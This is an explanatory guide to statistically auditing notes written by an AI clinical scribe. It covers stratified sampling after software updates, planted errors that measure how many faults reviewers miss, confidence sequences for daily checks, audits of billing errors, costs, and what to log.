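At a million notes a month, a new version of the scribe writes its first 50,000 in about a day and a half. The auditor draws 600 of these at random. If the update causes a fault in 1 percent of notes, the chance that the sample contains none of the 500 faulty notes is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The monthly sample of 1,500 notes would include only about 75 of the 50,000, and the chance that it contains none of the same 500 faulty notes is about 47 percent.

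Ten reviewers could finish the 600 notes in a day. Ideally, the health system would go back to the old version while they work. If the vendor doesn't allow that, the new version will write about 33,000 notes each day the review continues.

The first notes may not be typical. If an update is installed on a Saturday, they will mostly come from urgent care, and a fault in the templates for routine visits might not appear until Monday. The sample would also have a 55 percent chance of missing a rarer fault that affects 0.1 percent of the notes.

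This part of the design works only if the health system knows when the software changes. Vendors may not supply version numbers, as Fox and colleagues found, so the health system's contract should require notice of updates. If the vendor updates the scribe every week, four samples of 600 would use 2,400 of the 3,000 reviews. In a month with no update, the auditor can add the 600 reviews to the random sample, which lowers the limit for a clean result to about 1,400 notes.

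### Weighting the parts into one estimate

To combine the samples, the auditor assigns each of the million notes to exactly one group. About 75 notes from the random sample fall into each of the two smaller groups, so the auditor adds them to the 600 reviews there. In this example, reviewers find 108 faulty notes.

| Group | Notes | Reviewed | Faulty | Estimated faulty notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
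| First 50,000 after the change | 50,000 | 675 | 27 | 2,000 |
| Other high-risk notes | 50,000 | 675 | 54 | 4,000 |
| All other notes | 900,000 | 1,350 | 27 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,700 | 108 | 24,000 |

As in any stratified sample, the auditor weights each group by its size. Each reviewed note represents about 74 notes in either of the small groups and 667 in the large one. Ignoring these weights would give an error rate of 108/2,700, or 4%, which implies 40,000 faulty notes in the million.

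The standard error is about 3,500 notes, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 17,200 to 30,800. A simple random sample of 2,700 would have had a standard error of about 2,900. The health system gives up some precision in the overall rate for a much better chance of catching a bad update.

If the auditor had reviewed only high-risk notes, projecting their 8 percent fault rate to the million would have given an estimate of 80,000 faulty notes. No weighting can correct this estimate, because the other notes had no chance of selection. Choi and colleagues give bounds that assume nothing about unreviewed records. Under those bounds, finding 48 faulty notes among 600 hand-picked ones is compatible with any total from 48 to 999,448 faulty notes in the million.

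Hand-picked notes can still contribute to the estimate if their results aren't extended to other notes. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a similar approach to deliberately chosen batches of ballots. If a nurse reports 40 suspicious notes, reviewers can read all 40, count the faults exactly, and use the random sample to estimate the faults in the other 999,960.

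### Planting errors without damaging a chart

The estimate of 24,000 includes only faults that reviewers would recognize. To measure how many they miss, the auditor mixes 300 altered copies of notes into the reviewers' work. Suppose the reviewers catch 120 of 150 planted inventions (80 percent) and 90 of 150 planted omissions (60 percent). If half of the 24,000 faults are inventions and half are omissions, dividing each 12,000 by its catch rate gives 15,000 inventions and 20,000 omissions, or 35,000 faults in total.

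Real catch rates may be much lower. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. If reviewers catch 30 percent of errors, the upper limit after 1,500 apparently clean reviews rises from 2,000 to about 6,650 notes. The post-change sample would then have about a 16 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 percent of notes, up from 0.2 percent.

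Good planted errors are hard to make. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a known error in one version. Of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 passed their checks. The rest usually failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally.

The original note may have its own faults. When the same researchers used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. An auditor should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer names that error.

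Planted errors must never enter the real record, so the copies should stay in review software that cannot write to patients' charts. A reviewer who catches a planted error may still ask someone to correct the patient's chart, which never contained the error. Someone who holds the list of planted errors must remove those requests before they reach the clinic, then confirm at the end of the month that all 300 copies are gone.

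The planted errors don't measure false alarms, so a second reviewer should check every fault reported in a real note. Planted errors may also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they normally are, because a tenth of the notes in the review pile contain one, and people who often find errors may read more carefully.

### Looking at the results every day

Managers will want to see results before the 1,500 random reviews are complete. If the auditor calculates an ordinary 95 percent interval after each of 20 equal daily batches, at least one interval will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time.

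With a confidence sequence, there is a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a method for yes-or-no records. The auditor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible number of faulty notes, K, and updates these probabilities after every review. A value of K stays in the interval as long as

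prior probability of K / updated probability of K < 20

For the true K, this ratio starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1 after every review. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20. This holds for any prior that the auditor chooses before seeing the data and that gives every K some probability, though a poor prior makes the interval wider.

An upper limit that stays valid when the results are checked every day is higher than one meant for a single look. After 1,500 clean reviews, the daily limit is about 6,850 faulty notes under a prior in which all fault rates are equally likely, compared with 2,000 for a single look. A prior with an average fault rate of 0.1 percent lowers the daily limit to about 2,600.

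The benefit comes when results are bad. Suppose the health system tolerates faults in 2 percent of notes, and reviewers find 15 in the first 250. Even with the prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the whole interval is already above 2 percent, so managers can act without waiting for the other 1,250 reviews.

The method requires a fixed list of notes reviewed in random order, so the auditor should draw from the previous month's complete list. If reviewers read each day's notes as they arrive, results from the first week will not describe the fourth week unless the fault rate stays the same.

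### Risk-limiting financial audits

For AI-coded claims, the health system may care more about the share of dollars billed wrongly than the share of claims billed wrongly. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, presents a confidence sequence for estimating the dollar share. The method limits the risk that the final interval misses the true share. The term "risk-limiting" comes from election audits, which limit the risk of confirming a wrong result.

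The auditor tests each possible misstated share, m, by betting against it with an imaginary dollar. After each review, the dollar grows or shrinks:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Z − μ)]

Z is the misstated fraction of the drawn claim, multiplied by the claim's share of all the money and divided by its chance of selection. This division corrects for drawing some claims more often than others. μ is the expected value of Z if m is correct, and λ sets the size and direction of the bet.

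Suppose the auditor bets against the possibility that 10 percent of the money is misstated, draws claims in proportion to their value, and sets λ to −1. In a long list, each correct claim multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.1, and each entirely false one multiplies it by 0.1. If 10 percent is misstated and every claim is either entirely right or wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A fair bet has at most a 5 percent chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. After 32 correct claims in a row, the wealth is about 21 dollars, so the auditor can rule out 10 percent. The confidence sequence consists of the values of m that the auditor hasn't ruled out.

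Shekhar and colleagues also use AI predictions of which claims are misstated. If the auditor knows the predictions are accurate, they can draw claims in proportion to their value multiplied by the predicted misstatement. If the auditor doesn't know how accurate the predictions are, they can draw claims in proportion to value alone and use the predictions to adjust the result, giving them less weight when they prove inaccurate.

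In simulations, drawing transactions by value took fewer reviews to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide than drawing them with equal probability. Accurate predictions reduced the number further. The method gave similar results on samples of 250 house sales from King County, Washington, but a computer model had generated the errors. These tests don't show how the method performs on real billing mistakes.

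*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a newer method on four sets of labels with known corrections. The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5 percent confidence for wildlife records from Kenya and names labeled in text.

| Method | Wildlife records | Names in text |
|---|---|---|
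| New method, choosing the most informative groups | 603 | 281 |
| New method, random order | 814 | 293 |
| Financial audit method, random order, adjusted with predictions | 2,016 | 233 |
| Financial audit method, drawn by predicted error | Over 5,000 | 1,575 |
| Yes-or-no method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | 4,021 | 435 |
| Ordinary interval, one look, true variance known | 1,481 | 119 |

A quarter of those audits had not reached the target after 5,000 reviews, which makes the figure of 233 less impressive. Drawing by predicted error did badly on the wildlife records. If a prediction wrongly treats an error as almost impossible, that record has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if drawn, so the auditor can make only small bets.

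The new method divides records into groups, by camera station for the wildlife data, and assigns more reviews to large groups with uncertain labels. It gives every record some chance of selection. A health system could similarly group notes by clinic and template. But an error of 2 percentage points is 20,000 notes in a million, so these results are little help with rare faults.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also keeps every record's chance of human review above a minimum. On human ratings of chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the best alternative needed 1,100. The method assumes that all records come from one unchanging process, so an auditor would have to start again after each software update.

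A separate option is to review some notes before they enter the chart. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence scores to decide which AI outputs a person should check first, while controlling the error rate. At a million notes a month, reviewing even 1 percent would mean 10,000 reviews a month.

### Two faults

Suppose the scribe swaps left and right in 1,000 notes scattered at random through the month. A new version also describes physical examinations that never happened in the notes for 500 telephone visits, all among the first 50,000 notes it writes. The health system then returns to the old version. The table shows the chance of catching at least one example with each sample, for perfect reviewers and for reviewers who catch 30 percent of faults.

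| Part | Scattered, perfect reviewers | Scattered, 30% caught | One version, perfect reviewers | One version, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 78% | 36% | 53% | 20% |
| Post-change sample | 45% | 16% | 99.8% | 84% |
| High-risk sample | 45% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Any of the three | 93% | 56% | 99.9% | 87% |

The high-risk sample can't detect the version fault because it excludes the first 50,000 notes after the change. The planted errors can't reveal either fault, but the auditor can use them to determine which columns to trust.

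For the scattered fault, reviewers would typically find two or three swapped notes with nothing else in common. If two of them came from the random sample of 1,500, the upper limit on swapped notes in the full million would be about 4,200. For the version fault, reviewers who missed nothing would find about six examples in the post-change sample alone. All six would come from telephone visits and the same version, so the health system would have a pattern to search for.

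### After a find

The health system should first test the suspected cause by running the affected recordings through both versions of the scribe. If only the new version invents examinations, technicians can search all 50,000 of its notes for telephone visits with an examination section.

Suppose the search finds 900 notes. Reviewers read them all and confirm that 480 are faulty. In the other 420, the doctor had a good reason to record a finding, such as a blood pressure reading that the patient took at home. The search misses another 20 faulty notes because they describe the examination under a different heading.

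A random sample of 600 of the remaining 49,100 notes would have only about a 22 percent chance of including at least one of those 20. A second search that uses different criteria may help more. If it finds 450 faulty notes, and 432 of them are among the first 480, the estimated total is 480 × 450 / 432, or 500. This assumes that the two searches miss notes independently. If both miss notes with the same unusual wording, the estimate will be too low.

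Clinicians then correct the charts and contact any patient whose care may have depended on a false finding. The billing office checks the related claims, because discovering the faults may start the legal time limit for returning overpayments. The auditor can also subtract the 480 corrected faults from the month's estimate and both its limits, as Shekhar and colleagues suggest for financial errors that a company corrects.

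When the vendor supplies a repaired version, the auditor treats it as another change and samples 600 of its first 50,000 notes.

### A fault the design misses

A patient tells the doctor in Spanish that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. The interpreter says in English that she is still taking it, and the scribe writes that down. A reviewer who understands only English compares the note with the recording and finds no error.

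*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether AI scribes would carry 20 scripted interpreter errors into the notes. The audit described here would miss such errors even if English-speaking reviewers read all million notes. The audit's planted errors would not reveal them either, because each planted error is a difference between the note and what the reviewer can understand in the recording.

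To find it, the health system needs bilingual reviewers and a separate sample of interpreted visits. It might also hear about the fault from a pharmacist who notices that the patient has stopped collecting the drug. Dai and colleagues hope to build a system that detects safety problems in users' comments as they arrive. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working program that combines clinicians' feedback with experiments, technical monitoring and cost tracking for a different clinical AI tool.

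### What the audit costs

At five minutes a note and $60 an hour, the 3,000 reviews take 250 hours and cost $15,000 a month. Five minutes may be too little. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft. If reviewers need 20 minutes to compare a note carefully with its recording, the cost rises to $60,000 a month.

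Planting 300 errors at half an hour each, including failed attempts, would add $9,000. The auditor can reduce this by reusing the altered copies with reviewers who haven't seen them. Second readings and tracing causes might take another 30 hours, or $1,800. The total is about $26,000 with five-minute reviews and $71,000 with 20-minute reviews, or 3 to 7 cents for each of the million notes.

Correcting faults can cost more than finding them. At $50 each, the 480 corrections in the example cost $24,000. If the bad version had run all month with the same 1 percent fault rate, the health system would have had to correct 10,000 notes, which would have cost $500,000. The post-change sample costs $3,000 with five-minute reviews, so it is probably the best value in the design.

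### What to log

Another statistician should be able to draw the same notes and reach the same estimate. To make this possible, the auditor has to save the random seed, the version of the sampling software, and the exact list of notes in its original order, with a checksum that reveals any later change to the list. The order matters because the same seed selects different notes from a re-sorted list. Lin and colleagues publish their seeds and most of their processed data so that others can reproduce their results.

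The auditor should finalize the list before generating the seed. Otherwise, someone could try several seeds and keep the sample with the fewest bad notes. The auditor should also record and date the confidence level, the prior and the stopping rule before the first review.

For each note, the log should include its group, its chance of selection, and any AI score that affected that chance. If the chances change as results come in, the auditor must save them at every draw, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the final scores. The log should also include the scribe's version, the template, the clinic and the type of visit, so that investigators can look for a shared cause of errors.

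The health system should keep the recording, the AI draft, the signed note, and each reviewer's original verdict along with any later change to it. The list of planted errors belongs in a separate file that reviewers can't open. If the vendor won't provide version numbers, the log should at least record when the scribe wrote each note, so that investigators can see whether a fault began on a particular day.
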